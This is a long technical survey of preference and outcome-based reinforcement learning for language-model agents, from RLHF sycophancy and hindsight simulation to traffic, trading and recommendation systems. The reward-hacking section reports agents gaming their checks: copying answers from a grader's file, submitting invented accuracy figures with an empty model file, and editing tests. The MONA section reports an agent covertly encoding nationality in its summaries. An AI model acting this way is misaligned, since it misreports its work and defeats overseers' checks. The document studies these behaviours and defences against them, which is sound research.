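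*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a more biased policy. In its analysis, training increases agreement with the user if, among the original policy's replies, those that agree tend to have a higher learned reward. Its remedy adds a constraint that stops agreement from rising and otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. But the labels still contain no information about what happened to the people who took the advice.

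Adding more raters does not necessarily help either. If the same working conditions affect all of them, they may all make the same mistake, and the usual check for agreement between raters will not detect it.

### Partial return and regret

Raters often compare fragments of trajectories, or single replies from a longer conversation. It is then unclear whether a label reflects what happened within the fragment or how good the decisions were. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two models of such preferences.

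The usual one assumes that people prefer the fragment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside it. The alternative assumes that they prefer the one with less regret:

regret = Σ_t [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ].

V* is the expected future return if the agent acts as well as possible from now on, and Q* is the same quantity after it first takes action a. Regret therefore measures how much the decisions in the fragment cost, compared with the best ones available. If the environment is predictable, the formula simplifies to

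regret = V*(start) − [ partial return + V*(end) ].

In one of the paper's examples, one fragment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far. The second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

The two models also treat luck differently. In the earlier choice between a safe return of 5 and a gamble worth 3.6 on average, the safe action has a regret of 0 and the gamble has a regret of 1.4, whether or not the gamble pays off. Someone who judged by regret would favour the safe action even after seeing the gamble pay off.

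To find out which model describes people's preferences better, the researchers recruited participants online and taught them to drive a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model fitted these better, with an average log loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made, so neither model predicted individual choices well.

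In a predictable environment, the two models give the same ranking of complete trajectories that start from the same state, because the trajectories have equal start values and no further reward is available after they end. The distinction therefore matters mainly when comparing single steps or groups of steps.

It also affects how to interpret the training of chatbots. Developers commonly treat each reply as a separate one-step task and ignore later turns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that this can still suit long conversations if raters judge by regret. The score learned from their labels then approximates the advantage under the best policy, which is zero for the best action in every state and negative for the others. Choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is therefore also best for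 the whole conversation.

If developers add up the learned scores over a trajectory, the total can reward an agent merely for taking more or fewer steps. Comparisons between fragments of equal length determine only differences in score, so adding 0.1 to every step's score would not change which fragment the scores favour. But an agent trained to maximise the total would gain an extra 0.1 for each additional step and might avoid finishing. Subtracting 0.1 from every step's score would encourage it to stop early.

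*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) looks at influencing raters to follow a chosen preference model. However, a label based on regret reflects the future only as the rater estimates it. The participants could see the destination and the sheep on the grid, but a customer reading a false product description cannot see that the end state is bad, and the description makes it look better than it is.

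### Judging with hindsight: RLHS

In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), raters see a simulated outcome before they judge. Liang and colleagues tested it on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a simulated customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot can see a table of their prices and features, and the customer has to ask about them. The training data came from the following process:

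1. The customer talks to a chatbot and decides whether to buy a product.
2. A language model that acts as a simulator reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
3. A simulated rater compares this experience with one from another chatbot and chooses the better one.

Ordinary preference training leaves out the second step. The simulator does not take the chatbot's replies as input, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by describing a product more favourably.

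The team scored the customers' decisions by their true utility. This is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, after training on 10,000 pairs, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
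|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings, smaller simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. Yet they were almost completely satisfied. With immediate ratings, PPO had a significantly lower true utility than DPO, which suggests that optimising a misleading label more effectively does more harm. With Llama-3-8B, immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course tasks, while hindsight ratings substantially improved true utility.

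In a study with 200 people, each participant received a requirement and consulted one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots, both trained with DPO. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase, if they made one, met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the study counted returns as regret.

| | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
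| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed equally good until people learned the outcome, so immediate ratings could not have told them apart. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, used prewritten chatbot replies and did not involve the participants' own money. It is good evidence that first impressions can mislead, but weaker evidence of how much people would benefit in real shops.

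RLHS also depends on its simulator. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-70B, a model about ten times the size of the chatbots. Using Llama-2-7B to simulate its own customers' outcomes instead lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12 with PPO. But checking whether a television has a certain feature is much easier than simulating the effects of medical or career advice over several years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not be enough for outcomes that develop in several stages.

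A correct simulation can still leave out information the rater needs. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight ratings mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it, found that it had the racks, and had no reason to complain because they never learned about the cheaper one, though the true utility was 770/950, or 0.81. In the main version of RLHS, raters see the result only for the chosen product. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that shows raters full information about every option, but this is rarely possible outside a simulation.

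### Exploiting the measured outcome

Labels based on consequences use a measured outcome as a proxy for what people want, so training can raise the measurement without bringing them closer to it. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, if a repair agent passes its tests by editing them, outcome-based labelling marks that trajectory as better, and preference training makes such edits more likely.

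*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models from 2024 and 2025 took such shortcuts in multi-step tasks. When asked to search a large service log for certain records, OpenAI's o3 found a file meant for the grading program and copied the answers from it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that it tested only for plausible numbers and an existing model file, and submitted invented numbers with an empty file.

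The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but relied mainly on SFT afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, but the two models differ in their entire post-training. The two Claude models also went through reinforcement learning and had no exploits, so it does not always lead to shortcuts. The breakdown by task type is less reliable. It lists rates as low as 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3, but the stated design allows only about 70 observations per type, so even one exploit would give a rate of about 1.4%.

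Exploits were more common in longer tasks. They were rare in chains of one or two steps, then rose sharply at five. The extra opportunities in a longer chain would, on their own, produce a steady rise rather than a sharp one. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself. In harder versions of the tasks, where an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12, the exploit rate rose to 22.3% for R1-Zero and to between 1% and 2% for the two Claude models. For any one model, an increase this small could be chance.

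*BAITBENCH* (2026) found much higher rates in more recent agents. It planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of the runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. This rate is not comparable with Thaman's because the shortcuts were planted deliberately. Agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends that studies report how much opportunity agents had to inspect the tests and whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed. It does not conclude from comparisons between models that larger ones generally exploit loopholes more.

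### Better checks or approval in advance

The simplest response is to make the measurement harder to exploit. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code, varied intermediate results and verified each step. These changes reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. They work against known exploits, and Thaman expects better models to find subtler ones.

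Other remedies have been less successful. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning would also miss many cases. Among Thaman's models with visible reasoning, 28% of exploits came without an explicit justification. The other 72% had one, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what happens later, so an agent gains nothing from an early action that secretly makes a later reward easier to get.

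In one experiment, a Gemini agent first wrote tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. A separate model rewarded valid and correct tests but ignored how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a better set of hidden tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the hidden tests. The researchers had told the agent to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it learned.

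In another experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. The agent learned to signal the nationality through the tone of its summaries under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA. However, it did learn to do so under MONA when the overseer's judgement came from letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring that model's decision. IPR and HPL estimate values in the same way, so their step labels can have the same flaws as the final score.

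Farquhar and colleagues criticise RLHS because, they argue, feedback based on outcomes can reward plans that no overseer understands. They argue that approval in advance will be safer for systems much more capable than people. But approval in advance has its own danger, since people in Liang and colleagues' study approved of bad advice when they could not see where it led. MONA doesn't solve that problem, because a flattering or false reply is a single action, and an overseer who likes it will reward it.

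The choice depends on whether the overseer or the measurement is easier to fool. Hidden tests of a program can be more reliable than someone's first impression of the code, as long as the agent cannot access the tests. If an agent can tamper with the measurement over many steps, approval in advance is the better choice, but the agent then learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and would first improve monitoring. If the cancellation agent's overseers shared the staff's preference for discounts, MONA would train the agent to offer them, because the training would never use the higher return from asking the question.

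## Outcome training in traffic control, trading, recommendation and sales dialogue

The company with the cancellation agent can compare offering the discount with asking the question because its staff tried both and the results are in its accounts. But developers often also need the returns of actions that nobody took. Traffic engineers can get these from a simulator, traders can get them from past prices, and an online shop can check a recommendation against what the customer later chose.

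### Scoring traffic signals with a value model

A traffic-light controller repeatedly chooses which lanes get a green light, and a poor choice can cause a queue that blocks the next junction minutes later. *DGLight* (Yu, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for this job. At each junction, the model reads how many vehicles are waiting or approaching in each lane, writes a short analysis and picks one of four signal phases, such as green for east–west through traffic. The green light lasts 30 seconds.

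The returns come from a separate value network, which is not a language model. Yu first trained it in CityFlow, a traffic simulator. It learns to estimate Q, the expected future return, for each phase by moving its prediction closer to

r + 0.8 · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′).

Here r is a penalty proportional to the queue length, s′ is the next traffic state and a′ is a phase available in that state. The discount factor of 0.8 gives each decision 80% of the weight of the one before, so about 90% of the weight falls on the first ten decisions, or roughly five minutes.

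Yu then froze the value network and let the language model control the simulated traffic, storing each state and the network's scores for all four phases. During GRPO training, the model writes several answers for each stored state, and each answer's reward is the stored score of the phase it picks. IPR has to play a task out five times to value one action, whereas this method only looks up a score. However, the language model learns to agree with the value network even where the network is wrong.

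In one published setting, an answer without a valid phase gets a reward of 0, but the queue penalties should make the reward for every valid phase zero or negative. Unless the code rescales the rewards, GRPO would favour invalid answers, though the starting model may have written too few of them for this to matter.

That starting model was LightGPT, an earlier traffic controller that had already gone through imitation and some refinement with a value model. The table shows average travel times in seconds on one dataset from each of two Chinese cities:

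| Controller | Jinan | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama model | 1,064.2 | 1,091.0 |
| Random phases | 597.6 | 621.1 |
| LightGPT | 277.4 | 316.1 |
| LightGPT, then GRPO on six-step simulated returns | 277.7 | 318.0 |
| DGLight | 275.9 | 316.6 |
| Advanced-CoLight, not a language model | 274.7 | 304.5 |

The untuned model did worse than choosing at random, and almost all of the improvement came before DGLight's training began. LightGPT's training used both imitation and outcomes, so the study doesn't show what SFT achieved alone. DGLight shortened LightGPT's travel times on four of five datasets, but by at most 1.5 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Training directly on simulated returns over three or six steps slightly lengthened LightGPT's travel times on all five.

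### When the reward is too weak to learn from

In *OracleTSC*, Jacob, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, with no SFT on traffic data, to train general-purpose models to control a single simulated junction. The models chose a signal phase every ten seconds.

The first reward was the negative of the queue length. Queues grow when more cars arrive, whatever the agent does, so this reward carries little information about the chosen phase. With REINFORCE, average travel time under a 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 506 seconds before training to 440 after one simulated hour, then rose to 717 after four. With PPO, it ended between 325 and 702 seconds, depending on the learning rate.

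Jacob and colleagues made three changes:

- The reward became the reduction in the queue since the previous decision, which removes much of the effect of heavy traffic.
- They subtracted a fixed hurdle of about two to four vehicles from every reward.
- They added a bonus for consistency. The model answers eight times, and the chosen phase earns the bonus if it matches the most common answer and also clears the hurdle.

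Suppose the agent tries two phases in the same state, and one shortens the queue by 1 vehicle and the other by 4. Without a hurdle or any other baseline, training reinforces both. With a hurdle of 3, the weights become −2 and +1, so training reinforces only the second. The hurdle acts as a crude substitute for V, the state's average return, while the model's learned estimate of V is still inaccurate. It does not change which phase has the highest expected reward.

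The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at a junction in Hangzhou:

| Reward | Average travel time | Average queue |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 594.9 s | 138.6 |
| Reduction in queue | 391.1 s | 117.0 |
| With consistency bonus | 204.0 s | 71.1 |
| With hurdle | 174.8 s | 56.9 |
| With both | 146.9 s | 45.5 |

Both remedies helped a great deal, but the table doesn't establish that using both is better than using the hurdle alone. The 146.9 seconds comes from the best of three training runs. The other two reached 173.2 and 243.5 seconds, for an average of 188. Small specialised networks achieved travel times of 104 to 117 seconds at the same junction.

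The reward also covers only the ten seconds after each decision. Jacob and colleagues train on each decision separately, without adding up rewards from later ones, so they test long-run travel time but do not train for it.

### Investment recommendations in three stages

In trading, recorded prices can replace a simulator. If the agent is too small to move the market, those prices show what every possible trade would have earned.

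Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, used this to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes a report on a company and ends with one of five recommendations, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". The three training stages cover, in order, the structure of the report, the evidence for its claims and the recommendation. Each stage begins with SFT, continues with GRPO and ends with more training on selected examples of the model's own outputs.

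The SFT examples start from the recommendations of OpenAI models, whose full reasoning is hidden. A second model infers steps that could have led to each recommendation, and a third writes them out. SFT therefore teaches the trained model to use a professional format and argue plausibly, but not necessarily to follow the reasoning that produced the recommendations.

To measure outcomes, the team calculated a score for each company and day:

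score = 0.3 z_3 + 0.5 z_7 + 0.2 z_15.

Here z_k is the return on the smoothed share price over the next k days, divided by the share's recent volatility. The top 15% of scores are labelled "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", then 38% "hold", 12% "sell" and 3% "strong sell". In the third stage, the model receives more reward when its recommendation matches this label.

Xiao and colleagues tested the model on past prices from June to August 2024. The averages below cover five companies and a fund that tracks the American stock market:

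| Model | Average return over three months | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 1.8% | −2.4% to 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.5% | −0.2% to 4.0% |
| Both | 5.0% | 2.4% to 8.1% |
| GPT-4.1, without further training | 3.2% | 0.4% to 5.6% |

The full method beat SFT alone on all six assets. But the team had also built SFT examples to support the recommendations that later prices justified, so outcomes had already influenced the SFT model. Six assets over one summer are also a small sample, especially because large American shares tend to rise and fall together. The published figures aren't fully consistent either. NVIDIA's Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) is 1.88 in the text but 2.72 in the table.

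The researchers warn that too much reinforcement learning can erode the report structure learned in SFT. They recommend the model for research support but not for high-stakes trading.

### Reward training from a random start

*AllocFlow* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of what imitation contributes, using a trading system that is not a language model. The system combines a frozen network that summarises hourly price histories with a second network that turns random noise into a complete portfolio of 20 cryptocurrency futures. Positive weights are bets that a price will rise, and negative weights are bets that it will fall.

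The second network first learns to imitate an existing trading strategy. It then proposes eight portfolios for each moment in the training data. A program scales them to the same size, holds each one for the next 24 hours of recorded prices and calculates its Sharpe ratio. GRPO compares the eight Sharpe ratios.

| Training | Annual return after fees | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.8% | 29.1% |
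| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (average of five runs) | 51.4% | 12.8% |

Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning produced "no meaningful trading". The system still placed trades, but it did no better than an untrained network and lost 75% a year. With 4.8 times as many training steps, its bets grew to 4.5 times its capital, and its losses exceeded that capital.

The team's explanation is that random portfolios differ in score mostly by luck, so the network learns very little from comparing them. Without SFT, the Llama model could not learn the card game because the scoring program could hardly read its answers. In both cases, imitation made the agent's attempts worth comparing. The test did not perfectly isolate the effect of imitation, since removing it also removed the terms that keep the system close to its imitation-trained version.

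The trading system can become profitable even if the strategy it first imitates is not. It lost money after imitating a simple trend-following rule, but reinforcement learning then made it profitable. Starting from the best of the four teacher strategies still gave the best final result.

The choice of reward also mattered. Training on total return instead of the Sharpe ratio raised the annual return to 60.6% but increased the largest fall to 16.8%. Training on another reward meant to adjust for risk led to a loss of 10.6% a year.

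### Why backtests can mislead

These trading results are backtests, which replay past prices and calculate what an agent's trades would have earned. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, surveyed the field up to September 30, 2026 and counted how many of 80 studies reported four basic safeguards:

| Safeguard | Studies reporting it | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test periods in the right order | 50 | The agent learns from the future |
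| Trading costs | 47 | Frequent trading looks free |
| Control for survivorship | 48 | The test includes only assets that lasted or did well |
| Rules for carrying out orders | 47 | The agent trades at prices it could not have obtained |

Trading-R1 illustrates the first and third risks. Its data run from January 2024 to May 2025, and its three-month test period is the summer of 2024. The team kept those months out of training, but the model could still learn from later months which companies had done well. Its base model, Qwen3, dates from 2025, so the pretraining text may also describe the test period. The companies are mostly large and successful, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a rising market and a focus on AI-related shares biased the model towards buying.

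AllocFlow's test is stricter. It starts in November 2024, after the training data end, and each week the system can trade only the 20 assets with the highest volume over the previous 60 days. Without retraining, the system also did well on six months of data from 2026.

The system's profit still depends heavily on trading fees. It trades almost twice its capital every day at a fee of 0.05%, so fees come to about 36% of its capital a year if turnover counts every purchase and sale. Doubling the fee would reduce the annual return from 51% to about 15% if its trading stayed the same. The backtest also assumes that the system's orders never move prices, which becomes less realistic as it trades more money.

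### Deciding what to find out before recommending

Rec-R1 rewrites a search query in a single step, whereas *ChainRec* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) decides over several steps what to find out before it ranks a list of products. The agent receives a user and 20 items, one of which the user later chose. It can call tools that summarise the user's long-term tastes, the user's recent interests or an item's reviews. After about five steps on average, it asks for a ranking and stops.

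The part they train is the planner, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that chooses the next tool. It first goes through SFT on the tool calls that a stronger model made in successful attempts. The SFT planner then produces varied trajectories for the same task, and a program scores each one:

R(τ) = ranking quality − λ × number of tool calls.

Ranking quality is 1 if the chosen item comes first, 2/3 if it comes second or third, 1/3 if it comes fourth or fifth, and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets the penalty for each call. The trajectory with the higher score becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair, or the shorter one if the scores are equal.

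This setting suits DPO on whole trajectories because the tools are language models that run without random sampling. The same call after the same history should almost always return the same summary, so the luck term that makes the multi-turn loss inexact is close to zero.

The researchers tested the planner on Amazon products, Goodreads books and Yelp businesses, with five kinds of task for each. Across the 15 combinations, adding DPO raised ranking quality by an average of 1.8 percentage points over SFT alone, with gains ranging from 0 to 5 points. The number of steps hardly changed, from 4.9 to 5.1, so the improvement came mainly from choosing different tools rather than gathering much more information.

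Some of the comparisons with earlier agents are less impressive than they look, because ChainRec still scored below chance. Putting the 20 items in random order would score 15% on average, and ChainRec scored below that in three of the five Yelp tasks. In one of these, with users who had little history, it scored 13.7%, more than three times the best earlier agent's 4.3%.

The outcome is also only a partial measure of how good a recommendation is, because the users made their choices without seeing ChainRec's rankings. Ranking an item first counts as a mistake if the user would have loved it but never came across it.

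### Sales conversations without a sale in the reward

*Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the cancellation agent's task. Its lead authors work at NoDesk AI, a company in Hangzhou. Their method, GOPO, trains agents for online shops. At each turn, an "expert" model picks one or more skills from a fixed list, and a second model writes a reply that must follow them.

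Neither of GOPO's reward formulas includes purchases, although the paper describes the reward as tied to the end results of the business. The expert model is rewarded for choosing the same skills, in the same order, as a teacher model. The second model's reward is a weighted average of GPT-4 scores for qualities such as compliance with the shop's rules. Despite its name, GOPO uses no preference pairs and trains both models with policy gradients.

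Suppose the teacher lists three skills. Choosing all three in order earns 1, choosing only the first earns 0.75, and choosing an unlisted skill earns 0, even if it would lead to more sales. If the teacher shared the staff's habits in the cancellation example, the expert would learn to offer the discount. As written, the formula also gives 1.59 for choosing the teacher's first skill three times, so the program presumably prevents repeats.

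The main test score is closer to a business result. It gives credit for identifying what the customer needs, providing information that encourages a purchase and guiding the customer forward, with less credit for each extra turn. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an internal shop dataset and on MultiWOZ, a public collection of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels:

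| Training | Shop dataset | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.745 | 0.613 |
| SFT | 0.836 | 0.702 |
| PPO | 0.858 | 0.750 |
| GOPO | 0.924 | 0.754 |

GOPO clearly beat SFT on both, but its advantage over PPO on MultiWOZ was tiny. Some of its lead may come from dividing the work between two models, since adding the expert to an untrained 14-billion-parameter model raised the shop score from 0.433 to 0.735. Xu and colleagues report no purchases or other results from live customers, so the size of any commercial benefit is unknown.

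### How far ahead the returns look

The systems differ widely in how much of the future their training takes into account:

| System | Source of the training signal | Period covered | Imitation-only comparison on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGLight | Value network trained in a simulator | Mostly the next five minutes | No |
| OracleTSC | Simulator | Ten seconds | No |
| Trading-R1 | Past share prices | 3 to 15 days | Yes |
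| AllocFlow | Past cryptocurrency prices | 24 hours | Yes |
| ChainRec | A user's recorded choice | One task, about five steps | Yes |
| GOPO | Teacher's skills and GPT-4 scores | One turn at a time, added over the conversation | Yes |

None of these returns measures the real-world results of an agent's actions. The traffic studies simulate cars using traffic counts from real roads, and the trading studies simulate trades at real prices. ChainRec uses real choices, but the people who made them never saw its recommendations. GOPO's training scores are judgements about the conversation.

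A long delay before the outcome also does not mean that an agent has learned to plan over many decisions. Trading-R1 scores each recommendation separately, using results from up to 15 days later. The recommendation doesn't affect the next day's prices, so a mistake cannot take the agent into an unfamiliar state, as a bad edit can in software repair. AllocFlow and OracleTSC also score each decision separately. ChainRec covers only about five steps, but its score depends on how all of them work together, so it is better evidence about the planning that a repair agent needs.

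## Online reinforcement learning compared with preference pairs

ChainRec's preference pairs all came from the SFT planner. DPO then changed which tools the planner called, so the trained planner could reach states that few of the pairs covered.

This gap can become large for the cancellation agent. Suppose the agent starts by copying the staff, and the company builds preference pairs from 1,000 of its conversations. The agent offers a discount in about 700 of them and asks a question in about 300. After training on the pairs, it asks the question 95% of the time. Its success now depends mostly on how it handles customers' answers, but less than a third of the data covers this. With online training, the new agent generates the next 1,000 conversations, and about 950 of them include the question and what follows.

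With fixed pairs, the company can check the data before training and reuse it, and no customer has to deal with a half-trained agent.

### Between fixed pairs and online training

ETO and IPR collect new attempts before each round of training, so their data is never more than one round out of date. Online DPO shortens each round to a single batch. For each prompt, the current model writes several replies and a judge scores them. The model then trains once on the pair made up of the best and worst replies.

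Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compared these options on the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model in *Apertus 1.5*, a report on open models from Swiss universities. The reinforcement learning used mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks whose answers a program could check. Multi-IF tests whether a model keeps following instructions over several turns.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
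|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning, although its judge rated only helpfulness while the reinforcement learning rewarded the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. Preference pairs are therefore not inherently weaker. But the online and fixed pairs differed in more than when they were collected. A pool of 24 other models wrote the fixed replies, and a different judge scored them on four qualities. Fixed pairs written by the SFT model itself would have better isolated the effect of timing.

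Online DPO also used more replies than reinforcement learning. It used 1.9 million, eight for each of about 243,000 prompts, while the reinforcement-learning run used about one million. With the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle replies, so the team trained on fixed pairs first.

Results on agent tasks are mixed. SFT beat GRPO on software repair, Agentic-DPO roughly matched GRPO in customer service, and PPO did much worse than ETO on household tasks. These studies differ too much in data and tuning to support a ranking of the methods.

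### One GRPO update

Suppose a repair agent attempts the same bug four times, and only the first attempt passes the tests. One GRPO update then works as follows:

1. The current model makes the four attempts in separate sandboxes. The training program records the probability the model gave to each token it wrote.
2. The tests return 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The average return is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives relative advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58.
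4. Every token the agent wrote gets the advantage of its attempt.
5. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits.
6. The updated model makes the next attempts, usually on other tasks.

The limits in step 5 come from PPO. As Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026), in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write it, the objective for attempt i is

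(1/n_i) Σ_t min( ρ_t A_i, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ).

Here n_i is the number of tokens in the attempt, A_i is its advantage, and ρ_t is a token's current probability divided by the recorded one. The clip function keeps the ratio within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at 50% probability gets no further upward push above 60% if it came from the successful attempt, and no further downward push below 40% if it came from a failed one.

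If all four attempts begin by reading the same file, their updates to the probability of that step cancel. Dividing by n_i makes the cancellation less exact when the attempts differ in length. It also penalises each token in a long failure less than each token in a short one.

DPO could make three pairs from the same attempts, each with the success as the better item. GRPO's weights also depend on the size of the returns, which these pairs don't record. In the earlier choice between a safe return of 5 and a gamble worth 3.6 on average, an agent that picks each half the time averages 4.3. Before division by the standard deviation, the safe action's advantage is 0.7 and the gamble's averages −0.7, so training favours the safe action.

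The division can reverse this in small groups. With two attempts whose returns differ, the advantages are +1 and −1, however large the difference. The gamble wins 60% of its comparisons with the safe action, so training favours the gamble, as DPO does. With four attempts, training still slightly favours the gamble, but with eight it favours the safe action.

### When every attempt gets the same return

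If all four attempts fail, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. If all four succeed, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. Either way, the task has no effect on the update. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The chance of this depends on how often the agent solves the task:

| Chance of success per attempt | All 4 returns equal | All 16 returns equal |
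|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 85% |
| 10% | 66% | 19% |
| 50% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 81% | 44% |

GRPO therefore learns most from tasks that the agent solves some of the time. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about small-scale training, describes a first run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the task was too hard. SFT on a few hundred examples solved the same problem for a search agent whose queries had all been malformed.

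Pairs built only from the agent's own attempts have the same weakness, because attempts with equal scores can't form a pair. ETO and Agentic-DPO avoid this by using an expert's trajectory or action as the better item, so they can learn from a task the agent always fails.

### What online training improves

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether online training improves individual decisions. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly using GRPO with 16 attempts per task.

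For the 4-billion-parameter model, they collected states from the runs of both the starting model and the trained one. In each state, they sampled 16 actions from each model and compared the average quality. They did this on two tasks:

- In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, reads the test results and revises it. An action's quality is the share of tests that the program passes.
- In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The researchers calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards.

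They also created error states, by making a bad move in FrozenLake or having a small model damage the program in DeepCoder-MT.

| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose better, ordinary states | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model chose better, after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Starting model succeeded from an error state | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model succeeded from an error state | 38.5% | 51.3% |

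Online training made the agent better at recovering from errors but slightly worse at choosing the next action in ordinary states. The same pattern appeared in training on DeepCoder-MT, where the final reward rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10.

The quality measures may understate how good the trained model's decisions are. In DeepCoder-MT, a program that fails most tests but reveals the cause of a bug counts as a poor action. In FrozenLake, the measure assumes perfect play after the action, which is unrealistic for either model. The errors were also artificial, so the agent may recover differently from its own mistakes.

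The comparison is with the same model before this training, not with an SFT model, so it doesn't show that online training teaches recovery better than SFT does. Online training should help because the agent keeps reaching states caused by its own errors, but DAgger and on-policy expert corrections also train the agent in such states.

The trained model's advantage also depended on having enough turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter models solved at least once in eight attempts:

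| Task and full turn limit | Base, quarter of turns | GRPO, quarter of turns | Base, all turns | GRPO, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL (tool calls), 24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCodeSQL, 10 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

With a quarter of the turns, GRPO's advantage disappeared on database queries and became a disadvantage on the other three tasks. On DeepCoder-MT, the 8-billion-parameter base model scored 42.8%, compared with 31.5% for the GRPO-trained version.

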